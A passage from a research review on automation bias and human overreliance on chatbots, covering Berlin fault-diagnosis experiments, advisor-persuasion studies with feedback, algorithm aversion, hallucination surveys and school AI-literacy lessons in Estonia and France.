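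An earlier Berlin experiment exposed some of its 24 participants to false diagnoses from an automated aid during training. Bahner and colleagues reported that these participants later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard a warning. But they didn't check more when the aid reported no problem.

| Failure met in training | Checking while the aid reports no fault | Checking of the aid's diagnoses |
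|---|---|---|
| Missed alarms | More than after a warning alone | No difference |
| False diagnoses | No difference | More than after a warning alone |

Bahner and colleagues conclude that the students judged the alarm and the diagnosis separately, and they consider this desirable. This was reasonable, since the diagnoses in the 2008 training had all been correct. Someone who distrusts only the part of a system that fails can still benefit from the rest. The drawback is that trainers have to include failures of every function, as Bahner and colleagues recommend.

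This counts against the idea that breaking a chatbot makes people check its answers. If missed alarms don't make operators check the diagnoses of the same aid, getting a chatbot to reveal a password may not make people check the dates it gives them. A safeguard failure seems at least as different from a factual error as a missed alarm is from a false diagnosis. The teenagers who audited AI systems also behaved somewhat like the Berlin students. They looked for the kind of fault they had just learned about and paid less attention to factual errors.

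Distrust may spread more readily between a chatbot's functions, though. An alarm and a diagnosis are easy to tell apart, but a chatbot gives refusals, sums and historical facts in the same window and tone, so users may not think of these as separate functions. Bahner and colleagues also mention an experiment by Muir and Moray in which distrust did spread from one function of a system to another. The girl who doubted ChatGPT's medical knowledge because it couldn't multiply generalized in a similar way.

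### One false diagnosis at the start

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reported a larger experiment on whether one false diagnosis makes people less likely to accept the next one. The 88 participants were engineering students who had practised finding faults by hand and had been told to always check the aid. For half of them, the aid misdiagnosed the first fault of the working session, then gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses followed by a false one. The other half had the same sequence without the early failure.

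Nine of the 44 students who hadn't experienced an early failure followed the last diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. This is the best evidence from Berlin that experiencing a failure reduces commission errors as well as increasing checking. But if one more student who had experienced an early failure had followed the aid, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

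Nearly all of the difference came from students who had seen only five correct diagnoses in between:

| Correct diagnoses before the last failure | Followed the aid, no early failure | Followed the aid, early failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

The effect may have worn off as the aid kept working, but these numbers are too small to tell. Among students who hadn't met an early failure, those with the longer run of correct diagnoses made fewer errors, whereas growing complacency would have led to more.

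The records of what students checked are more informative because they cover every diagnosis, not only the last. Among students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, which took about two hours, those who had seen the aid fail early opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, and the others opened 92.0%. This difference did not change significantly over the session. It was small because nearly all the students checked nearly everything. They were paid, knew how to check, and had just been told to do so, which makes them quite unlike most people who ask a chatbot a question.

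The students who checked more didn't take significantly longer. The researchers didn't report how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so general distrust could explain part of the drop in errors. But the checking records make it more plausible that these students were better at telling right diagnoses from wrong ones, since a few readings are enough to do that in this task. An operator who suspects every diagnosis can still accept the correct ones after checking them. A chatbot user who can't easily check an answer is more likely to guess whether it's right.

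### Trust recovered but checking stayed high

The students also rated how much they trusted the aid on a ten-point scale. An early failure lowered their ratings sharply, and five correct diagnoses weren't enough to restore them. According to Reichenbach and colleagues, it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one failure. Even then, the ratings stayed below those of students who had seen only correct diagnoses. The second failure lowered trust again, but by less than the first.

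After two hours, the students' trust had mostly recovered, but their checking hadn't fallen, and they still checked more than the comparison group. Measuring trust alone would have suggested that the early failure had lost most of its effect. The mismatch went the other way in the hacking competition, where competitors reported less trust in AI but handed it more of their work.

Reichenbach and colleagues explain the results with two feedback loops. Each correct diagnosis raises an operator's trust slightly, so she checks less. If nothing goes wrong, she has saved effort and checks even less the next time. A failure lowers her trust and makes her check more, and it has a much stronger effect than any single success.

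This account fits the trust ratings better than it fits the checking. Even students who hadn't seen an early failure showed no significant decline in checking over the two hours. In the experiment with 56 students, people opened fewer readings over time, but they dropped those that were merely useful and kept opening most of those they needed, which looks more like efficiency than carelessness. Two hours may be too short for carelessness to develop. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such changes usually take months or years in real work, so we also don't know how long the benefit of an early failure would last.

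### Why some students checked and still followed the aid

In the experiment with 88 students, 11 followed the last false diagnosis. Of these, 6 hadn't opened all the readings needed to disprove it, but the other 5 had. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had decided and asked what the readings had shown.

Four of the five students who checked the readings but still followed the false diagnosis couldn't recall those readings correctly. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, which would have fit the aid's diagnosis, but it had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he couldn't clearly explain why he had followed it anyway. Among the 77 students who caught the false diagnosis, only 4 had trouble recalling what they had checked.

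Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". The students kept opening the right readings but no longer paid attention to them. The experiment with 56 students points to the same explanation. Of the 18 who followed the false diagnosis, 11 had opened all the necessary readings. Those who followed it spent no more time on each reading than usual, while those who caught the error slowed down.

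The students' recall is imperfect evidence for this explanation, because they may have misremembered the readings to fit the diagnosis they had just accepted. But whether they overlooked the numbers or misremembered them, opening the readings didn't stop them from accepting the diagnosis.

The same can happen when people check a chatbot. A pupil might open the source it cites, see a page on roughly the right subject and accept the answer without noticing that the page contradicts it. A workshop that teaches people to click on sources could therefore lead them to open more sources without reducing the number of wrong answers they accept. To test this, researchers would have to count the errors people catch as well as the sources they open.

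### Can training prevent automation bias?

Manzey, who worked on the Berlin experiments, also reviewed the research with Raja Parasuraman in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). According to the abstract, automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", and simple practice doesn't overcome complacency.

This seems to contradict the experiment in which one early failure cut commission errors by about three quarters. Much of the contradiction disappears if "prevented" means "eliminated", because some students who had seen the aid fail still followed a false diagnosis or missed a fault.

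The Berlin results also support what the review says about instructions. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail, yet 80% of those who had only been told this overlooked the first missed alarm. Simple practice doesn't help either, probably because an operator who practises with a reliable aid mostly learns that it is reliable. The students who improved had practised with an aid that failed.

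The review is right about warnings and routine practice, but its wording is too broad if "training" includes experiencing failures. Manzey himself doesn't seem to have thought the review ruled out such training. In a 2012 article that cites the review, he, Reichenbach and Onnasch still suggest that trainers consider giving operators practical experience of failures.

A more pessimistic reading is possible, that experience protects people only against the kinds of failure they have seen. If so, training can't prevent automation bias in general, because trainers can't include failures they haven't thought of. The Berlin aid had only a few functions, so its trainers could cover them all, but a chatbot can be wrong about any subject, and a new model may make different mistakes from the last one.

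The Berlin participants were engineering students, so the claim about experts matters too. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment in which pilots used an aid to deal with ice on their aircraft. These pilots made more correct decisions than pilots without an aid when its advice was right, but fewer when its advice was wrong, even though the feel of the aircraft then contradicted it. Professional experience evidently doesn't always stop people from following wrong advice, but the experiment doesn't show whether professionals would learn as much as students from an early failure.

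### Later experiments

The Berlin researchers tested students within hours of the first failure, but in a later experiment with a similar simulation, the 45 participants were tested a week after training. They had trained for three and a half hours with an aid that either was fully reliable, missed faults, or misdiagnosed them. In the test, all participants encountered both kinds of failure. Those whose aid had missed faults in training were very prone to follow a wrong diagnosis, which suggests that experiencing one kind of failure still didn't protect people against the other a week later. Training had produced differences in trust, but these disappeared during the test.

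Participants in this experiment also made many more errors when the aid misdiagnosed a fault than when it missed one. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) similarly found that the first time an aid failed, wrong advice hurt people's accuracy much more than missing advice did. This may be because people who get no advice have to think for themselves, while wrong advice gives them an answer to accept. Chatbots usually give some answer, so most of their failures are the more harmful kind.

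In a less encouraging experiment, 40 participants trained for three hours with automation that was either fully reliable or right only half the time, then worked with automation that was either fully reliable or right 60% of the time. The reliability of the automation in training had no strong effect on their performance or complacency. Participants could choose how much of the work to automate, and most chose a level that relieved them of most tasks but left the decisions to them. This freedom may have reduced the influence of training. People may also respond mainly to how the current system is working, so that earlier experience soon matters little.

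### Working out why a system failed

None of these participants tried to make the aid fail, so the experiments can't show whether people learn more from causing a failure than from encountering one. A study of pilot training bears on the related question of whether people learn more by working out a failure themselves than by having it explained first.

*Using problem-based exploratory training to improve pilot understanding of autopilot functions* (van Leeuwen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 45 Dutch pilots spent two hours in a flight simulator learning to use an autopilot. They practiced scenarios in which its sensors or other parts failed, flying each one twice. Before the first attempt, one group of 15 was told what would go wrong and how to respond. A second group had to work it out alone, and a third had to do so with two hints. All three groups knew the solution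 before their second attempt, so they differed only in how they had first encountered the problem.

The pilots then flew six test scenarios, some with familiar failures and some with new ones. Those who had worked things out with hints diagnosed the failures correctly more often than either of the other groups. Those who had worked alone were faster than those who had heard the solutions first at choosing an autopilot function that still worked.

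This is some support for hands-on exercises over demonstrations, as long as someone helps participants understand what went wrong. People who trick a chatbot by trying one prompt after another may succeed without knowing why, and an instructor's hints could help them learn how the system works.

But van Leeuwen and colleagues tested the pilots right after training and measured how well they understood failures, not how much they relied on the autopilot. The researchers also asked the pilots to name the failure after every test flight, so they soon knew to look for one. The Berlin students' task was closer to a chatbot user's, because they had to notice an error after a run of correct answers. Still, the error came from the same aid they had trained with, whereas someone who breaks a chatbot at a workshop may use a different one at home.

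## People advised by an assistant that is always wrong

Unlike the Berlin students, a chatbot user who accepts a wrong answer may never find out it was wrong. Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on how much this matters. Some participants received ground-truth feedback, meaning they learned the correct answer after each conversation with a chatbot, and others didn't.

The researchers in these experiments told the chatbot which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie, and nobody tried to break it. In other ways, the participants were more like everyday users than the Berlin students were, because they discussed questions in their own words with a language model that gave reasons for its answers.

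### How the experiments worked

Participants first answered 30 questions alone and rated their confidence in each answer. Every question had two possible answers, and most were about physics, probability or logic. One was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone drops a rock from a floating canoe into the pool. (It falls.) The questions were so hard that students in the first experiment got 49% right, about the same as guessing.

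The participant then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The instructions warned her that the advisor might be wrong. In the first four conversations, the assistant built up a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. For these conversations, the researchers picked four questions she had felt sure about, two she had got right and two she had got wrong. An assistant that was always wrong therefore tried to talk her out of two right answers and supported two wrong ones.

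In the fifth conversation the assistant always disagreed with her, and the researchers recorded whether she switched to its answer. They had preregistered their predictions before analysing the data.

### Four wrong answers in a row

The first experiment gave 123 students feedback after every conversation, while the second gave 128 other students none. In the fifth conversation of the second experiment, 89% of the students whose assistant had been wrong four times switched to its answer, as did 90% of those whose assistant had been right four times. The researchers had expected that even without feedback people would notice something wrong with a bad assistant and follow it less.

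This comparison is weaker than it looks because the experiments took place at different times and the students felt unsure about the fifth question, so they had little reason to resist the assistant's advice. The third experiment, with 420 students, fixed both problems. The researchers assigned feedback at random, and as the fifth question they used the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the assistant's wrong advice now contradicted an answer the student strongly believed.

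With feedback, the assistant succeeded 67% of the time if it had always been right before and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the rates were 38% and 48% respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The table gives the share of people who switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation:

| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
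|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbot | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Chatbot | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Chatbot | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | Chatbot | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | One-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | One-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 | Chatbot | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Another person | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the third experiment, the good assistant's fifth answer was wrong, and more people accepted it with feedback (67%) than without (38%). They had learned from the feedback that the assistant was reliable, so they believed it over their own correct answer. Honest feedback on a chatbot that is usually right could therefore increase overreliance on its rare mistakes. A workshop that shows people only failures avoids this by giving them a misleading sample of what the chatbot can do.

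### Did people judge the answers better?

Feedback made people less willing to follow a bad assistant, but they may just have become more likely to reject whatever it told them. The first experiment allows a rough check, because the assistant's fifth answer was right for about half the students. Across all three track records, the students adopted 76% of the right answers and 82% of the wrong ones. The difference wasn't significant, and it is the opposite of what we'd expect if they could tell right answers from wrong ones. They were also no more accurate after the conversation (47%) than before it (51%).

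Jones and colleagues had predicted that right answers would be more persuasive than wrong ones, and that people with a bad assistant would think harder about its arguments and so separate true claims from false ones better than people with a good assistant. On one of their two measures of this second prediction, the result was significant in the opposite direction. Feedback seems to have changed response bias and left discrimination about where it was, close to zero. That change is sensible when an assistant is always wrong, but with a mostly accurate chatbot it would be general distrust, and people would lose more right answers than they gained.

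People did better when they felt sure of their own answer. In pooled data from the four experiments, chatbots succeeded more often with right answers than with wrong ones, by an estimated 1 percentage point or so for people who were 50% confident and about 17 points for people who were 90% confident. Similarly, the teenagers spotted an image generator's errors about crochet and sharks because they knew the subject. But confidence is an imperfect guide to knowledge, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

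Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, but those who said they enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder. This is a mildly encouraging sign that teaching people a habit of checking could help.

The students without feedback also resisted bad arguments to some extent. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded 53% of the students who disagreed with it, compared with 83% for the one that was always right. But this resistance didn't carry over to the fifth question. The researchers suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. If so, suspecting an error doesn't make people more careful next time unless they find out they were right.

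These results all come from short conversations, mostly with students who earned nothing extra for correct answers. People might resist bad advice more when a mistake would cost them money. They might also learn more from hundreds of conversations over several months than from four in an afternoon.

### Hints and human advisers

Half of the students in the third experiment saw only a one-line message naming an answer, instead of having a conversation. These hints persuaded far fewer people (17% overall, against 42% for conversations). But with feedback, students still followed hints from a source with a good record more often than hints from one with a bad record. The researchers had expected the record to matter more in conversation, because people could get to know the assistant, but they found no significant evidence of this on their main measure. Students may have learned only whether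 the source tended to be right or wrong. The conversation itself then made the advice more persuasive, which would explain why the discredited chatbot still persuaded 21% of students while the discredited hint persuaded only 6%.

In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone received feedback. The researchers didn't tell people which they had, but 94% of those with the chatbot recognised it as an AI. Over all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the chatbot 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time. The chatbot was much more persuasive with a perfect record than with a mixed one, but a perfect record hardly helped the human advisers. This may be because they often explained even right answers badly, as when one claimed that Mount Everest isn't a mile tall.

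The researchers had also predicted that a good record would make the chatbot more persuasive than it was in the first conversation. The increase was small and not statistically significant, because people already trusted the chatbot at the start. When GPT-5 disagreed with someone in the first conversation, it changed their mind 83% of the time. Most people therefore seem to start with plenty of trust, which exercises that show failures could reduce.

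### What participants said about the assistant

After the last conversation, participants rated from 1 to 7 how often the assistant had been wrong. With feedback, the averages were 3.0 for the assistant that was always right, 4.6 for the mixed one and 5.6 for the one that was always wrong. Without feedback, they were 3.0, 4.0 and 4.0. Students who never saw a correct answer still rated the worse assistants as wrong more often, but they followed all three equally often.

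Participants' ratings generally changed more with the assistant's quality than their behaviour did. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports a similar gap. People's overall opinions of generative AI were related to how often they asked for its advice, but not to how much they relied on the advice they received.

Participants were also poor at explaining why the assistant was wrong. In the first experiment, those with the worst assistant thought it was about as likely to have made honest errors (5.7 out of 7) as to have been instructed to mislead them (5.9), though only the second explanation was true. Someone who breaks a chatbot has a clearer explanation because she knows she tricked it, but she may therefore still trust its ordinary answers.

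### The feedback people get from breaking a model

A player who gets a chatbot to reveal a password sees at once that it has failed, much like the participants who received feedback. This similarity is probably the best argument from these experiments for letting people break models. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) adds some support. When following an AI's prediction made people less accurate, they trusted it less on the next task, but only if they learned the outcomes.

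The comparison is limited, though. The students received feedback on whether the assistant's factual answers were right before deciding whether to believe another. The player learns that the chatbot fails to protect a secret, but not how often it gets dates wrong.

An organiser could design a better match by borrowing from the first experiment. Participants would commit to an answer, let the chatbot argue with them, answer again and then learn the correct answer. The experiment's conversations lasted little more than a minute on average, so this would fit into a lesson. The organiser should include questions on which the chatbot is right, to avoid teaching general distrust.

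Feedback may not always be as necessary as these results suggest. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, found that people trusted accurate advisers more than inaccurate ones whether or not they received feedback. One explanation is that people rely on their own knowledge and trust advisers who confidently agree with them, which works if the people themselves are usually right. Jones and colleagues deliberately made this method useless by choosing questions that each person had got wrong half the time. A nurse can learn how reliable a chatbot is from its disagreements with her about nursing, but much less from its disagreements with her about tax law.

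### Does the lesson last when feedback stops?

People get feedback during an hour-long workshop but almost none after they go home. The four experiments didn't test this change, because participants received feedback either after every conversation or not at all. Those who had learned to doubt the assistant made their fifth decision minutes after the last correction.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly. In the study, 577 US adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. They did not see the results of these later attempts until the study was over. Bids averaged $0.27 among people who had seen one failure, $0.24 among those who had seen three,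 and $0.21 among those who had seen five. Participants thus still applied what they had learned from the failures after feedback stopped, though only for the rest of one session.

In the 2017 study *It Takes Two to Tango*, people practised predicting an AI's answers to questions about images. In a later test without feedback, those who had received instant feedback during practice predicted better than those who hadn't. But each comparison involved very few people, and being able to predict a system's answers isn't the same as deciding when to rely on them.

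Neither experiment tested what happens in the days after a workshop, when the chatbot gives many answers that look fine, some of them wrong. The Berlin students kept checking for two hours, but they could confirm each diagnosis. A chatbot user who doesn't notice a wrong answer will see it as another success, which could weaken the workshop's effect even though the chatbot is still making mistakes.

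### People who avoid an algorithm after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) documented people learning too much from failures, whereas the worry so far has been that they learn too little. In five studies with more than 2,300 participants, people and a statistical model forecast the same things, such as how well an applicant would do on a business degree or how a US state ranked for departing air passengers. Participants chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or on a human's, which in most of the studies were their own.

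The model outperformed the human in every study, with human errors 15 to 29% larger in forecasts about students and 90 to 97% larger in forecasts about air passengers. But in the four studies that varied what people saw beforehand, those who had seen the model's forecasts alongside the true results were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't. Of the people who saw both the model's and the human's forecasts, 83% saw the model do better, and even they were less likely to choose it. The effect among these people wasn't significant in one of the four studies, but it was in a larger replication. People consistently lost confidence in the model after seeing it err, but they usually didn't lose confidence in the human after seeing the human make larger errors.

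Demonstrations of AI failures could do the same harm. A pupil who has watched a chatbot garble a map might go back to guessing, and guess worse than the chatbot. However, participants in these studies generally had to accept or reject all of the model's forecasts, which is an unusually stark choice. They could also fall back on their own forecasts, and the model's forecasts came with no attempt to persuade them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, later found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Chatbot users can always edit an answer or ask again, so they may be less inclined to give up on a chatbot after a mistake.

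Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), however, argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement, and note that the influential evidence for aversion comes from people who had just seen an algorithm err. Both findings can be true if people trust algorithms at first and lose that trust when they see mistakes. This fits the 2015 studies, where participants who had not seen the model perform had more confidence in it than in the human. But some people reject good advice without first seeing mistakes. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US Military Academy and of the public rejected correct advice from an algorithm more often than they followed incorrect advice.

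People seem to react less strongly to errors by generative AI. In the diagram experiment, a tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth $0.45 to someone who cares only about her average winnings, and one that succeeds half the time is worth $0.25. The group with the worse tool bid only 6 cents less, although it was worth 20 cents less. People bid too little for the better tool and about the right amount for the worse one. Some of the low bids may reflect people's doubts about their own ability to write a prompt. Since everyone saw at least one failure, the experiment can't show how much the first one matters.

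Anthis and colleagues also expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, but found no significant difference in the bids. If this result holds for chatbots, the absurd mistakes that organisers like because audiences remember them may be no better than ordinary ones at changing how much people use AI.

### Users who have met hallucinations

Chatbot users also come across errors outside experiments. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports an online survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations, which are plausible but false outputs. About two thirds of the chatbot users among them had noticed one. Asked how this affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a minor drop and 31% a significant loss.

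These answers are hard to interpret. Someone whose trust hadn't changed may have learned nothing, or may have been sceptical from the beginning, as some said they were. Other people lost trust during the survey, when the researchers showed them an example. One wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust", and wondered about giving up ChatGPT. We can't tell from the survey whether that person did, or whether the loss of trust lasted.

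Of the users, 38% said they always verify what a chatbot tells them, 51% said they verify selectively, and 11% said they never do. Some who claimed to check everything still accepted the chatbot's summaries uncritically.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) used a browser extension to record how often people actually checked a chatbot's answers. The 199 participants answered six factual questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong on three of them, and were free to look things up. Of these participants, 82 (41%) visited websites other than AI tools for every question, and 63 (32%) did so for none. The share who always checked is close to what people claimed in the survey, but the share who never checked is about three times as high. The survey involved different people and tasks, and the participants here knew that the extension was tracking them, which may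 have led some to check more than usual.

There was no detectable difference in how often people looked up the chatbot's right and wrong answers. People who generally trusted chatbots more checked less. Most people in this experiment seem to have followed a habit rather than reacted to signs of error. Visiting more websites also didn't predict more correct answers. Similarly, some Berlin students opened the right readings and still accepted a false diagnosis.

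## Two AI lessons for school students, one read and one practised

If people check a chatbot's answers mostly out of habit, a lesson might teach them that habit. Two studies measured how lessons about AI changed school students' behaviour. In Estonia, Puppart and Aru had students read a text about how ChatGPT works and fails. In the French study *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, pupils tried out prompts and judged the answers in a two-hour workshop.

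The Estonian students did not accept significantly fewer wrong answers after reading the text, while the French pupils used a chatbot more carefully in several ways. But the studies differ in too many other ways to show that practice works better than reading. No one in either study attacked a chatbot. The French workshop comes closer, because pupils saw prompts fail, but they were trying to get good answers, unlike the teenagers who set out to break AI systems.

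### Reading about ChatGPT's failures

Puppart and Aru recruited students aged 18 and 19 from ten schools and randomly assigned them to read one of two texts. Both texts began with a short introduction to ChatGPT and its uses, which was all the control group read. The other group also read about how ChatGPT predicts the next word, how to write prompts and what kinds of mistake to expect. Screenshots showed real errors, including one in which ChatGPT described an Estonian statesman as a wrestler. These students spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading, compared with 0.9 minutes in the control group.

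Everyone then worked on eight maths puzzles written for pupils four or five years younger. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of GPT-4o's solution, and four of the eight solutions were wrong. For each puzzle, students chose either to use GPT-4o's solution or to pick an answer from a list.

On average, students who had read the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong solutions, compared with 55.9% in the control group. This difference was not significant (Welch's t-test, t = −0.73, one-sided p = .236). They also rejected 36.8% of the right solutions, compared with 19.1% in the control group, and this difference was significant (Student's t-test, t = 2.35, p = .025).

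With 19 students in one group and 17 in the other, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published averages runs from a fall of 27 percentage points in the acceptance of wrong solutions to a rise of 13. The paper's title is therefore too definite in stating that such a lesson "does not reduce over-reliance". Puppart and Aru acknowledge the small sample but suggest that a larger study would probably not find a large effect either, which their data are too imprecise to show.

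They also left out five students who spent less than 30 seconds on the longer text. They describe no such rule for the control text, so they may have removed the most careless readers from only one group. If anything, this should have made the longer text look more effective than it was.

The increase in rejected right solutions is harder to explain. One plausible explanation is that the text made students distrust ChatGPT in general. Puppart and Aru doubt this, because students would then have accepted fewer wrong solutions too. But acceptance of wrong solutions did fall by 7 points, and the true fall could well have been as large as the 18-point fall for right ones.

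The design of the test may also have contributed. When a student declined ChatGPT's solution, that answer disappeared from the list of options, so if it was correct, she could no longer get the puzzle right. The researchers did this to discourage students from declining automatically. But the text had just told students that they should verify facts and that ChatGPT is no replacement for thinking. A student who declined a correct answer so that she could work out the puzzle herself was counted as rejecting good advice, even if she would have reached the same answer. There was no time limit, so she could have worked it out before deciding, but not every student will have realised that this was better. In ordinary use, someone who sets aside a chatbot's answer to work out a problem can still use that answer if it turns out to be right.

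Two of the tips in the text, to ask ChatGPT the same question several times and to ask for its reasoning, were no use with a screenshot.

Some of the wrong solutions contained obviously absurd answers. In one, an object weighed minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students accepted the result. In another, ChatGPT gave an age of 6 although the puzzle allowed only 3, 8, 12 or 14, and 21 students accepted it. Students who know that ChatGPT makes mistakes still have to read its solution closely enough to notice one.

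Reading the text didn't make students take longer over their decisions. Those who spent longer on wrong solutions tended to accept fewer of them (a correlation of −.41), which Puppart and Aru link to slower, more analytical thinking. However, those who spent longer on right solutions tended to reject more of them (.35). Slower students seem to have rejected more solutions whether they were right or wrong, which doesn't show better judgement.

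### Trying prompts and judging the answers

The French pupils were aged 13 to 15 and attended the same school. Part of their workshop explained how language models produce text and why they invent facts, reproduce biases or agree too readily with the user. In the practical exercise, pupils predicted whether a prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt. The workshop also covered adding context to a prompt, asking follow-up questions and checking whether an answer is plausible and consistent.

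Two days later, 76 of these pupils worked on six science problems with a live chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Another 40 pupils who hadn't attended the workshop did the same. Each problem came on paper with a suggested prompt. Three prompts contained the details the chatbot needed, and three were too vague to get a good answer. The researchers didn't tell pupils this. Pupils could use the suggested prompt or write their own, rate the chatbot's answer and ask follow-up questions. They then wrote a final answer in their own words.

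Pupils who had attended the workshop used 51.5% of the weak prompts, compared with 66.7% in the control group (p = .044). They used 74.4% of the good prompts, compared with 79.2%, a difference that wasn't significant. After using a weak prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the control group (p < .001). The groups didn't differ in how often they asked one after a good prompt.

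The follow-up questions are the most encouraging result. A pupil who asks another question after a vague answer is trying to improve on the first answer, which is much of what teachers hope for. Among the workshop pupils, follow-up questions after weak prompts were also associated with final answers that scored about 5 points higher on a 20-point scale. The control group showed no such benefit, perhaps because they asked less useful questions. Part of the 5-point difference may exist because keener pupils probably ask more questions and write better answers.

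The overall improvement in final answers was much smaller. Workshop pupils averaged 11.4 out of 20 and the others 10.3. GPT-4o marked the answers, after the researchers had checked its marking against human marking on about a tenth of them. The difference was significant on the researchers' rank-based test (p = .040), but a t-test calculated from the published averages gives a p-value of about .10.

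The comparison between the groups also calls for caution. The researchers assigned whole classes to the workshop or the control group, and the 162 original pupils probably filled only six or seven classes, so one class with a good science teacher could account for a one-point gap. The groups had given similar answers to a questionnaire about AI beforehand, but that is weak evidence that they were equally good at science.

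In addition, the researchers excluded 27 pupils who had attended the workshop but missed the test at the end of the school year. Workshop pupils had to turn up twice to be counted and control pupils only once, so the workshop group may have ended up with a larger share of diligent pupils. The researchers excluded another 19 pupils who hadn't finished all the exercises. The difference in follow-up questions is large enough that these problems probably don't explain all of it, but the difference in final scores might not appear in a better-controlled study.

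### More selective, or readier to say no?

Use of weak prompts was about 15 percentage points lower among workshop pupils, while use of good prompts was only 5 points lower. The researchers tested whether the workshop reduced the use of weak prompts more than the use of good ones (an interaction between workshop and prompt quality) and found that a gap of this size could easily be due to chance (p = .22). The result is consistent with pupils getting better at telling weak prompts from good ones, but doesn't establish it.

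The reduction in use was significant for weak prompts and not for good ones, but this doesn't show that the two reductions differed. Both could truly be, say, 10 points, in which case the pupils became more willing to replace any prompt but no better at telling which ones needed replacing. The analysis does show that they used fewer suggested prompts overall (p = .018), so the evidence that the workshop changed response bias is stronger than the evidence that it changed discrimination.

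Both quantities can be calculated from the group averages in the two studies. As before, d′ measures discrimination, and a higher value of c means a stronger leaning towards rejection:

| Group | What they could accept | Accepted if good | Accepted if bad | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, control | ChatGPT's solutions | 80.9% | 55.9% | 0.73 | −0.51 |
| Estonia, read the longer text | ChatGPT's solutions | 63.2% | 48.7% | 0.37 | −0.15 |
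| France, control | Suggested prompts | 79.2% | 66.7% | 0.38 | −0.62 |
| France, attended the workshop | Suggested prompts | 74.4% | 51.5% | 0.62 | −0.35 |

In both countries, the lesson was associated with a shift towards rejection. Discrimination was lower after the Estonian text and higher after the French workshop, but neither difference is firmly established. When the French researchers calculated discrimination for each pupil, the workshop group scored slightly higher, but not significantly. They also found no difference in response bias, which they measured using β, calculated differently from c. Each pupil saw only three prompts of each kind, so these individual scores are rough, and the study could have missed a real difference in either measure.

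The French workshop pupils were more willing to reject prompts, but this doesn't seem to have harmed them. In the control group, pupils ended up with worse answers when they rejected a good prompt than when they accepted one. The workshop pupils didn't, presumably because they could write a decent prompt of their own. The Estonian students had no similar way to recover. When they rejected a right solution, they lost the correct answer, and when they rejected a wrong one, they usually chose another wrong answer.

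According to *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, the workshop mainly taught pupils how to respond once they had spotted a weak prompt, and did less to help them spot one. Pupils who were better at telling good prompts from weak ones wrote better final answers. This link looked stronger in the workshop group, as this interpretation predicts, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = .07).

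These results concern the questions pupils asked a chatbot, not whether they accepted its wrong answers. The French study's closest measure of that is how accurately pupils judged whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Both groups judged more accurately after good prompts than after weak ones, and on this measure the gap was significantly larger among workshop pupils (interaction p = .012).

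The researchers describe this as better monitoring of the chatbot's output, and say the improvement came after good prompts. Those prompts tended to produce good answers, so the workshop may have helped pupils recognise right answers more than catch wrong ones. That would still be useful, but it would reduce underreliance and leave overreliance much the same. The main results don't show separately how many right and wrong answers pupils believed.

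The exercise could even encourage some overreliance. A pupil who learns that vague prompts get poor answers may infer that careful prompts get correct ones, and stop checking answers when she thinks her prompt was good. Neither study tested this.

### What the questionnaires missed

Before the test, the French pupils filled in two questionnaires. One had 24 items about AI, covering topics including trust, usefulness and ease of use, and the other was about how they monitor their own thinking. Neither score predicted how well they did with the chatbot (correlations of .01 and .04). The workshop pupils had also answered the AI questionnaire before their workshop, and their scores didn't change reliably. The changes in individual pupils' scores didn't predict how well they told good prompts from weak ones either.

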